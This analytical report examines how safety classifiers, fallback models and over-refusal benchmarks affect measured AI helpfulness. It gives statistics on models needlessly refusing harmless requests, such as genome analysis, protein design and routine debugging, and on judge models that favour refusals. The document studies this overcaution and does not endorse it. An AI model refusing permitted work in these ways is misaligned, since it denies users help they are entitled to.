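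A small gap between the blended and refusal-as-failure scores therefore doesn't prove that refusals are rare. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a good example in SRE Bench, whose name refers to site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Another model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, or 74%, but the two scores differ by only 12 points, because the fallback-assisted attempts usually failed anyway. The published percentages give these counts:

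| Fable 5.1 at Vals AI | Blended | Fallback as failure | Solved with fallback | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 16 of 23 (70%) | 211 of 244 (86%) |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 32 of 195 (16%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |

On both tests, tasks with a fallback went worse than tasks without one. The classifiers may have flagged harder tasks, or the fallback model may have been less able to finish them. We can't tell which without a score for the same tasks with the classifiers off.

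The same problem makes the answered-only score a poor substitute for a test without classifiers. Nobody outside Anthropic's group of approved customers could test Mythos 5, so some evaluators tried to measure the model's ability from the tasks Fable 5 had finished on its own. But the classifiers determined which tasks those were. LatchBio, which tests AI models on biological data analysis, found that Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one benchmark. Across LatchBio's benchmarks, the model never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, but often refused to interpret human genomes. An excellent score on the tasks it answered could therefore be little evidence of its ability on the tasks it refused. LatchBio concluded that it was difficult to compare the model numerically with Opus 5, and described particular improvements in reasoning instead.

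When evaluators use an answered-only score, they should score every other model on the same tasks. If Fable 5 finishes 60 easy tasks out of 100 and gets 54 right, its 90% is not comparable with another model's 75% on all 100, because the other model might have scored 95% on those 60.

### Checking the figures for Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as parsing financial filings or making an animation. *The Batch* reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those that Opus 4.8 took over, for a composite of 22.0%. These numbers don't fit together, because

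$$0.65 \times 22.8 + 0.35 \times 17.6 \approx 21.0$$

For a composite of 22.0%, only about 15% of the tasks could have gone to Opus 4.8.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall pass rate of 22.0% for Fable 5 in Claude Code, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in the same software and 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent. The composite figure for Fable 5 is correct, but the paper's main results don't separate the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone.

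Fable 5 probably passed 23 of 101 tasks alone and 9 of 51 with help. These counts match both reported percentages and add up to the 152 tasks in the public set. They give a fallback rate of 34% and a composite of 21.1%. The missing point may come from repeated runs, since Sun, Han and colleagues ran some tasks three times and the split may cover only one run. The discrepancy is about one or two tasks, which is much too small to affect any conclusion about the model, but it matters to someone using the published shares to calculate the capability lost to fallback.

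Fable 5 scored 1 point below GPT-5.5 on the tasks it did alone and 2 points below on the composite, so the choice between these two rules barely changes the ranking. If refusals count as failures, however, and the reconstruction is right, Fable 5 passed 23 of 152 tasks (15.1%), slightly fewer than Opus 4.8. In that case, a developer without fallback would have done about as well with Opus 4.8, which is older and cheaper.

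Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the whole benchmark alone and 17.6% of the tasks it took over from Fable 5, so there is no sign that starting midway made it worse. This is weak evidence, because with around 50 tasks the standard error is about 5 points, and the flagged tasks may have been easier than average. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a newer version with 122 tasks, provides no further evidence because it doesn't include any Fable model.

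### What counts as one fallback?

Published fallback rates use different units. Artificial Analysis reported fallback on about 8% of tasks in its overall index for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. These figures don't show that fallback halved, because a task with one flagged request counts fully in the first but might add very little to the second.

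In long tasks, the share of attempts that involve the fallback model can be much larger than the share of turns it completes. Anthropic had groups of Fable 5.1 agents work together on ProgramBench, with Opus 5 as the fallback. Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of the attempts, but under 1% of all turns. We would expect this if flags were rare. If each turn had an independent 0.5% chance of a flag, 72% of attempts with about 250 turns would contain at least one.

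The refusal-as-failure rule would count all of those attempts as failures, although Fable 5.1 did more than 99% of the work. That score is fair for a developer whose program stops at the first refusal, but it is only a lower bound for one whose program can rephrase a request or skip a blocked step. How long the fallback lasts also matters. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench test of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 kept each rerouted task until the end, so one early false alarm could shift nearly all of the work to the weaker model.

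Evaluators should report the share of tasks affected, the share of turns or tokens affected, and the software the model ran in. On one of LatchBio's biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Outside biosecurity, most of its refusals came after it had begun the analysis, typically after it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. A test that only sends the opening request would miss these later refusals.

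The fallback rate on one benchmark does not reliably predict the rate on another, even when both cover the same broad subject. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, while Endor Labs gave it 200 coding tasks related to security and saw no refusals.

### Scores that change after release

Anthropic can adjust the classifiers without retraining the model, so a blended score can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which makes benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 before and after the change. Its report, *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, says the model's score on the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE fell by about 10 points to 54.8%.

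| Benchmark | At launch | After re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE: connecting systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE: debugging from a running system's records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents: professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

This drop is probably too large to be noise. The two APEX-SWE launch scores in the table average 65.5%, so the overall drop was 10.7 points. Even if each score had a margin of error of ±6 points, the margin for the difference would be only about ±8.5 points. The drop was also concentrated in debugging, which fits a classifier that mistakes ordinary diagnosis for an attempt to find security flaws. Mercor's comparison doesn't rule out other changes to the product, but the nearly identical result on professional services makes a general decline unlikely.

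Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, so the re-release removed just over half of Fable 5's lead. Someone who chose a debugging assistant based on the launch score would soon have been misled, even though the model's name was the same. Evaluators can reduce this problem by dating their scores and rerunning a small set of flagged tasks whenever the classifiers change.

A blended score can also rise because the fallback model has improved. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 with fallback. If Anthropic sent Fable 5's flagged requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, the blended score would probably show little or no loss, even if the classifiers blocked the same requests. Users of the app would be better off, so the blended score would describe the product accurately, but a developer without fallback would receive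 as many refusals as before.

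## How well do tests of needless refusal measure lost help?

Ordinary benchmarks contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so researchers have built separate tests for over-refusal. They collect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a person, a rule or a judge model labels each response as a refusal or an answer. These tests can show that a model refuses needlessly and what triggers the refusals. They are much worse at measuring how much help users lose, because researchers often choose the prompts to provoke refusals and the usual label doesn't record how useful an answer is.

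### How the tests are built

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts written by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, violent meaning, as in killing a Python process. Others mention violence in a video game, ask for a definition, or ask for a fictional character's private details. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that closely resemble the safe ones, such as a request about killing a person, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

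They read every response and sorted it into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. The model's parameters didn't change, so the 24-point drop in full refusals measures the effect of the system prompt. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 prompts, and 13 of those were about fictional characters' private details.

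*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used models to write and check its prompts. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each one as five harmless requests that other models might still refuse. Three more models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, which left 80,000 prompts. Newer models refused few of these, so Cui and colleagues also selected a hard subset of around 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused.

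This selection makes labelling mistakes more serious. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the rewrites were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would still be harmful. That would be roughly 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. The true number was probably smaller, but models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts, so some refusals in the hard subset may be correct.

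### Recent scores

For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six models on these tests and several newer ones in August 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, and a response counted as a refusal only if two models from other companies both judged it to be one. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
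|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PHTest | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| EVOREFUSE | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |

These models already do so well on XSTest that it can show almost no further improvement, though it could still reveal a new problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), for example, a defence against jailbreaks raised a model's refusals on XSTest from 12.2% to 15.6%. The defended model refused only 0.74% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks.

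The table leaves out prompts that a company's classifiers blocked. Anthropic's classifiers stopped 17.4% of the OR-Bench hard prompts before Opus 5 could finish an answer. Counting blocked prompts as refusals gives Opus 5 a refusal rate of 23.6% and moves it from first place to fourth on that test.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how responses are labelled. A common shortcut is to search for phrases that usually open a refusal. Over Jordan's full set of prompts, which included harmful ones, this rule gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave it 20.9%. The model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, whose refusals sound more conversational, the rule gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

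Small changes in wording can also determine whether a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a harmless choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain outcome came first. A test with only one version of each prompt could record either figure.

It is less clear whether safer models must refuse more harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues found that, among 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.89. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers in 21 open models. Airavata 7B refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen2.5 7B scored below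 1% on both. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers. Counting harmful answers is the better measure of harm, because a model can answer a harmful prompt safely without refusing, and counting refusals makes that model look unsafe.

### Why Fable 5 almost never refuses on Anthropic's test

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports very low refusal rates on a test of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The prompts cover 16 areas of the company's usage policy in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

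| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not available |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% |

These figures seem to conflict with Vals AI's results, in which Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The results differ mainly because the two tests sample different requests. Anthropic's prompts cover its whole usage policy, including subjects such as violence and child safety, while its classifiers target technical work in a few fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also ran Fable 5 with fallback switched on, so a blocked request that Opus 4.8 answered would presumably not count as a refusal. Fable 5 refused no more often than Mythos 5, which has no classifiers, so the test provides almost no information about how much help users lose to the classifiers.

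Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts, even without Fable's fallback. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeats the same task with a protein from a human, from a dangerous germ, and from a source under the tightest controls. Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3% of the harmless requests involving human proteins, about 80 times its refusal rate on Anthropic's test.

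Refusal rates on these harmless requests ranged from 0% to 91.5% across 19 models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. The earlier Opus 4.5 refused only 32.9% of the harmless requests but every request in the most dangerous group, so the increase in Opus 4.7 brought no gain in safety there. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of the most dangerous ones, so a model can separate the two fairly well.

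Anthropic's test is useful for comparing system prompts. On the requests tested, adding the claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5's rate of needless refusals from 0.01% to 0.49% and roughly halved the share of harmful requests it helped with, from 3.06% to 1.49%.

### Estimating the rate in ordinary use

A refusal rate on deliberately difficult prompts doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. OR-Bench's hard subset makes up less than 2% of the full collection, so a model that refused every prompt in the subset and no others would have a refusal rate of 100% on the subset and under 2% on the full collection. Even the full collection consists of prompts written to provoke refusals. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals.

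A better estimate weights each kind of request by its share of real traffic:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of harmless requests that are of kind $k$, and $r_k$ is the model's refusal rate for that kind. Al Hasan and Biswas use a similar adjustment to compare refusals about different social groups, so that a group doesn't seem to attract more refusals only because the test contains more hateful prompts about it.

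Take Sonnet 4.6's two measured rates and suppose, for simplicity, that it never refuses ordinary requests. The traffic shares below are invented.

| Kind of harmless request | Refusal rate | Share at a general chatbot | Share at a protein-design company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 94.9% | 45% |
| Sensitive subject | 0.40% | 5% | 5% |
| Protein design | 32.3% | 0.1% | 50% |
| **Weighted refusal rate** | | **0.05%** | **16.2%** |

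The same model refuses about one in 2,000 harmless requests at the chatbot and one in six at the company. Even at the chatbot, protein design accounts for over 60% of the needless refusals. An overall average would hide this loss, so only the biologists would know about it.

Weighting corrects the mix of subjects but not a biased choice of prompts within a subject. If researchers kept only the protein-design prompts that models had refused, the 32.3% would be too high whatever its weight. Sampling real requests avoids this bias, but needless refusals are so rare that a simple random sample would have to be very large. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 harmless requests would contain only about five refusals. A company could instead sample one in 10 requests about pathogens and one in 10,000 of the rest, then count each refusal in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 10,000. Logs of requests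 would still omit questions that people no longer ask because they expect a refusal.

Refusals also differ in how much they put users off. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this in public chat logs from 15 models, most of them now old. Models sometimes refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one by chance, so Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after each. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and six showed no clear effect. The logs included harmful requests that the model should have refused. Another message also isn't always a good sign, since some users were just retrying the refused request.

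### What a yes-or-no label misses

Many tests still measure only whether the model refused. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a judge model to classify each response as an unwarranted denial or not. Two vague sentences in reply to a detailed question would probably pass.

Röttger and colleagues' three labels help, but any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. The partial refusal label also covers very different losses. One Llama 2 response began with an objection to "killing time" at an airport and then listed ways to pass the time, so the user lost only a few seconds. A response that leaves out the one step the user needed could get the same label and be useless.

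Weidener and colleagues label each response as compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (such as changing the subject), direct refusal, or no usable response. On the most dangerous group of requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% by their main measure, but it answered only 16.2% in full. Most of the rest were partial answers. Holding back may be right for those requests, but the 19 models together also refused 20% of the harmless ones and gave partial or evasive answers to about another 18%, so a count of refusals would miss nearly half of the responses that fell short.

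Even this scale can miss an unexplained omission, because its definition of partial compliance requires an explicit caveat. To notice such an omission, a judge must know what a complete answer contains. Evaluators could write a checklist for each prompt before the test and apply it to answers from both the safer model and the baseline. Suppose a question about a medicine needs six facts, and the baseline gives all six while the safer model gives four and two warnings. The checklist would show that the user has lost a third of the needed facts. Yoon and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons detected losses of this kind without a checklist, but they depended on a judge model's preferences.

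Refusals vary as well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified 3,200 pairs of prompts and responses, from 16 models that each received the same 200 harmful prompts. The models failed to comply in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and partly in 4%. Safety filters blocked the remaining 2%. The reasons for not complying were:

| Reason given | Share |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
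| None | 23% |
| The model's rules forbid it | 6% |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% |

Li and colleagues argue that the most common reason given for refusing puts the blame on the user. That would be especially unwelcome to someone whose request was harmless, but all 200 prompts in the study were harmful, so it can't show how often harmless requests get this response. The study also didn't test how users react. It found that 39% of the responses that didn't comply provided a safer alternative, such as general information or a list of resources. A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish these from bare refusals. The 39% is somewhat uncertain because the judge model agreed with human labels for this feature only 83% of the time. The judge's label also doesn't show whether the alternative was any good.

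OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 also apologised in over 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A rule that identifies refusals by the words "I'm sorry" would now miss almost all of them.

### Replacing refusal with limited help

OpenAI's "safe completions", which it used in GPT-5, are an attempt to recover some of this lost help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a model that learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows. If a request could serve either a good or a bad purpose, the model can explain the general idea and leave out the operational details. If it has to decline, it gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response earns the reward

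$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.3 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1.0, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the general answer. The helpfulness score also rewards good alternatives, so a response can earn a high reward without giving the user what they asked for.

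To test the method, OpenAI took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and had a reasoning model grade the responses for helpfulness:

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | No value, such as a bare refusal |
| 2 | Safety education or general guidance, but no direct help with the task |
| 3 | Part of what the user wanted, or a concrete alternative |
| 4 | A full and clear answer |

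The safe-completion model scored more than a point higher on malicious prompts than a matching model trained to refuse, but only slightly higher on harmless and ambiguous ones. Most of the improvement therefore came on requests that the model shouldn't fully answer, where a one-point gain could simply mean a safety lecture instead of a bare refusal. Human reviewers compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

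The graded score can favor a model that gives dangerous answers over one that refuses, because OpenAI averaged helpfulness only over safe responses. Suppose two models each give full, safe answers to the same 80 of 100 prompts. The first refuses the remaining 20, so its average is 3.4. The second gives dangerous answers to those 20, which are excluded, so its average is a perfect 4. The bias was probably small in OpenAI's experiment, since the safe-completion model was about as safe as the model it was compared with, or safer. Comparing helpfulness only on prompts that both models answered safely would remove the problem.

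*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. The model still refuses the same requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, so its responses could become much more useful while its refusal rate stayed the same.

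## Can a judge model tell whether answers have become worse?

A judge model can usually detect a large decline in the quality of answers. But it also reacts to length, tone and layout, which safety training often changes, so it can miss a real loss or report one that didn't happen. Evaluators use judge models because human graders are slow and expensive. Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's shows how far to trust it, but few researchers do this. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge model had checked it against human judgment.

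### From verdicts to a helpfulness score

A judge can grade one answer at a time, either on a scale or as acceptable or unacceptable. It can also read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one or call a tie. Evaluators turn these choices into a win rate:

$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

If a safer model wins 40 of 100 comparisons with its baseline, ties 10 and loses 50, its win rate is 45%. Developers often report this number as "helpfulness", with 50% meaning no difference.

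A win rate measures how often one model's answers are better than another's, but not by how much. Suppose a safer model gives the same answers as its baseline to 90% of prompts and useless answers to the other 10%. If ties count as half a win, its win rate is 45%. Another model whose answers are all slightly less clear might score 30%, although most users would prefer this second model.

Grades on a scale give some information about how much worse an answer is, but they depend on the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the toxicity of sentences on different scales, then converted every rating to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the scale in the judge's instructions moved the average rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the discrepancy came from a scale running from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic".

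### How a loss can turn into a gain

Suppose that 80% of a baseline model's answers are acceptable, and that safety training reduces this to 75%. The judge passes 95% of acceptable answers and, by mistake, 20% of unacceptable ones. It therefore passes

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.20 = 80\%$$

of the baseline's answers and

$$0.95 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 76.25\%$$

of the safer model's. The judge reports a fall of 3.75 points instead of 5, which is too small but in the right direction.

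Now suppose that safety training has also made the bad answers more polite, and that the judge passes half of them as a result. The safer model's score becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.75 + 0.50 \times 0.25 = 83.75\%$$

and the judge reports a *gain* of 3.75 points. The loss disappears from the results once the judge passes 35% of the safer model's bad answers. A judge that makes the same mistakes on both models shrinks the loss, but one that makes different mistakes on each can reverse it.

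*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a similar case from a test of harmful answers. A model received a request in Telugu about an unauthorised deepfake advertisement. It gave step-by-step help in English and added a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section.

### Which features sway a judge?

Researchers have documented many features that affect judges' verdicts without making an answer better or worse. Five of them matter most for before-and-after comparisons:

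| Bias towards | How it could hide a loss | How it could invent a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Warnings and general advice pad out a less useful answer | The safer model gives the same help in fewer words |
| One position | The evaluator always puts the safer model's answer in the favoured place | The evaluator always puts the baseline's answer there |
| Attractive style | A vague answer has neat headings and courteous phrasing | The safer model writes plain paragraphs |
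| Confident tone | The safer model states its mistakes more firmly | The safer model admits real doubt |
| The judge's own model family | The safer model learned from examples that a model in the judge's family wrote | The baseline belongs to the judge's family and the safer model doesn't |

Family bias should largely cancel when both models are versions of the same one. Showing the answers in random order easily balances position bias, but the bias still pulls the win rate toward 50%. Suppose a safer model's true win rate is 40%, and the judge picks whichever answer comes first in 30% of comparisons, regardless of quality. With random order, the measured win rate is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50, or 43%. Judging each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties also gives 43%.

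In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that measures how easily such features change a verdict. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For style biases, a model rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. For position bias, they swapped the order of the answers. A stronger model then checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped any in which the better answer no longer seemed better. This left between 291 and 500 pairs for each of 12 biases, which did not include family bias. They tested 18 judges and measured the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. The table gives these percentages for five of the judges, all of which are now old.

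| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Position | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Prometheus 7B, trained as a judge | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 30.8 | 42.4 |

For the best judges, these percentages overstate the problem, because some wrong verdicts also became right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy over all 4,504 pairs fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The net change may understate the problem, since the check by the stronger model probably left rewritten pairs that were easier to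 judge than the originals.

High accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee resistance to these biases. Two of the judges, both reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, ranked 83% of the original pairs correctly, but the added features overturned 11.4% of one judge's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on examples of the 12 biases, its rate of overturned correct verdicts fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, and its accuracy on the original pairs barely changed. But they trained and tested it on the same kinds of bias, so we don't know how it would handle a new one, such as politeness in a refusal.

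### How users and judges rate refusals

Safety training produces refusals, so a judge that rates refusals too highly will understate the loss. Two studies suggest that some judges do this. Both use Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one or a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them and used it to sort the answers in almost 50,000 comparisons. Its categories included ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to live data. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Users judged ethical refusals less harshly if the prompt was highly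 sensitive, or if the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

Pasch gave the same pairs to two judge models in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025). The table shows the percentage of comparisons won and, in brackets, the win rate when ties count as half a win.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 (51.5) | 46 (50.5) | 50 (51.5) |
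| Technical refusal | 16 (35.5) | 27 (34) | 24 (28.5) |
| Ethical refusal | 8 (28.5) | 31 (40.5) | 27 (34.5) |

Pasch points out that ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. That comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because users called 41% of these contests ties and GPT-4o only 19%. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals trailed ordinary answers by 23 points with users, 17 with Llama and 10 with GPT-4o. The disagreement is still large, and it remained when Pasch adjusted for the length of the answers and their similarity to the prompt. GPT-4o and the users nearly agreed about technical refusals, so GPT-4o was not lenient towards every unhelpful answer. Pasch suggests that judges have learned from their own safety training to value ethical refusals. This fits the results, but neither study tests it.

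These figures imply that if safety training turned a tenth of a model's ordinary answers into ethical refusals, its win rate would fall by about 2.3 points when users judge and 1 point when GPT-4o judges, so GPT-4o would miss more than half of the loss.

Users aren't necessarily right, though. Some of their prompts deserved a refusal, and Pasch takes no position on whose ratings are better. Kireyev also notes that the data show how people voted but not whether they kept using the model, and that Pasch made no causal adjustment for factors such as the kinds of prompts that models tend to refuse. The missing adjustment matters less when comparing users with judges, because both rated the same pairs. To measure collateral loss, a researcher would need to repeat the comparison with current judges and only harmless prompts.

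### Controlling for length

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In its simplest form, the evaluator fits

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\Delta L$$

to the judge's verdicts, where $P$ is the chance that the judge picks the safer model's answer and $\Delta L$ is how much longer that answer is. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero leaves only $a$, the part of the preference that length doesn't explain. Suppose a safer model wins 55% of comparisons, which makes the left-hand side 0.2, and its extra length accounts for 0.4 of that. Then $a$ is −0.2, and the length-controlled win rate is 45%. An apparent improvement has become a loss.

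This is only a partial remedy. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) compared length control and three methods for reducing position bias on five human preference datasets. It measured how far a judge's confidence departed from people's choices among, for example, pairs in which the first answer was longer. None of the four methods reduced the length-related error by more than about 22% in the median case.

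Longer answers can also be better, and in that case length control removes a real difference. If safety training cuts two useful steps from a recipe, the answer becomes shorter and worse, and adjusting for length may hide the loss. In Pasch's data, an answer one standard deviation longer than average was about 11 points more likely to win with users but only 6 points more likely to win with GPT-4o. Removing the effect of length from GPT-4o's verdicts would therefore have moved them further from the users'.

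Length control makes least sense for refusals, since it estimates how a one-line refusal would do if it were as long as a full answer. Evaluators can avoid this problem by counting refusals separately, then reporting win rates for the remaining answers with and without length control.

### Equally accurate judges with different errors

Newer judges can be very accurate when the task is clear. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked ten recent reasoning models to mark Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard questions as right or wrong, and gave them the correct answers. They tested each model with three lengths of prompt and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs. The designs' accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%. Lower reasoning effort made no significant difference.

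The designs differed much more in the kind of mistakes they made. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the judge's errors were wrong answers that it accepted, and the rest were right answers that it rejected. With the longest and most detailed prompt, 52.4% were wrong answers that it accepted. If a judge is wrong about 3.5% of answers, a model's score would be about 2.2 points too high with the shortest prompt and 0.2 points too high with the longest. A developer who switched from the shortest prompt to the longest after testing the baseline could therefore measure a 2-point loss in a model that had not changed.

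Changing the judge model made an even larger difference. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash was especially lenient. In every design, at least 96.6% of its errors were wrongly accepted answers. This may be bias toward its own model family, since another Google model wrote the answers, but the experiment had no answers from other companies' models for comparison.

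The 96.5% is probably too high for judging helpfulness. The judges could see the correct answer, and most advice or writing doesn't have one. Also, for 553 of the 600 items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth, so any mistake that almost all the judges shared counted as correct.

### Checking a judge against people

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others, for example by winning a colleague's position. A single judge, a DeepSeek model, labelled whether each of almost 500,000 responses was a refusal.

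To validate the judge, five annotators labelled 60 responses, three to each response, and the majority label served as the truth. The judge agreed with the majority label on 88% of responses. It correctly classified 93% of refusals and 84% of other responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 between the judge and the majority and 0.62 between pairs of annotators. By this measure, the judge did about as well as a person. With only 60 responses, however, the 95% interval for the judge's kappa ran from 0.60 to 0.90.

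The same check showed that the judge's harm labels were useless. The judge labelled all 60 responses harmless, and it agreed with the majority of annotators 90% of the time only because they had marked 6 as harmful. Martorell and colleagues therefore did not report any results on harm. An overall agreement rate can hide this failure whenever one label is rare, and needless refusals are usually rare.

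They also had an OpenAI model judge 2,880 of the English responses. The two judges disagreed on only 151 (5.2%), but most of these disagreements were in the same direction. The DeepSeek judge alone classified 133 of them as refusals, and the OpenAI judge alone classified the other 18. The measured refusal rate was therefore 16.0% with the DeepSeek judge and 12.0% with the OpenAI judge. Much of the difference seems to come from responses that replace the user's goal with another one. The instructions told both judges to count these as refusals, but the OpenAI model sometimes didn't.

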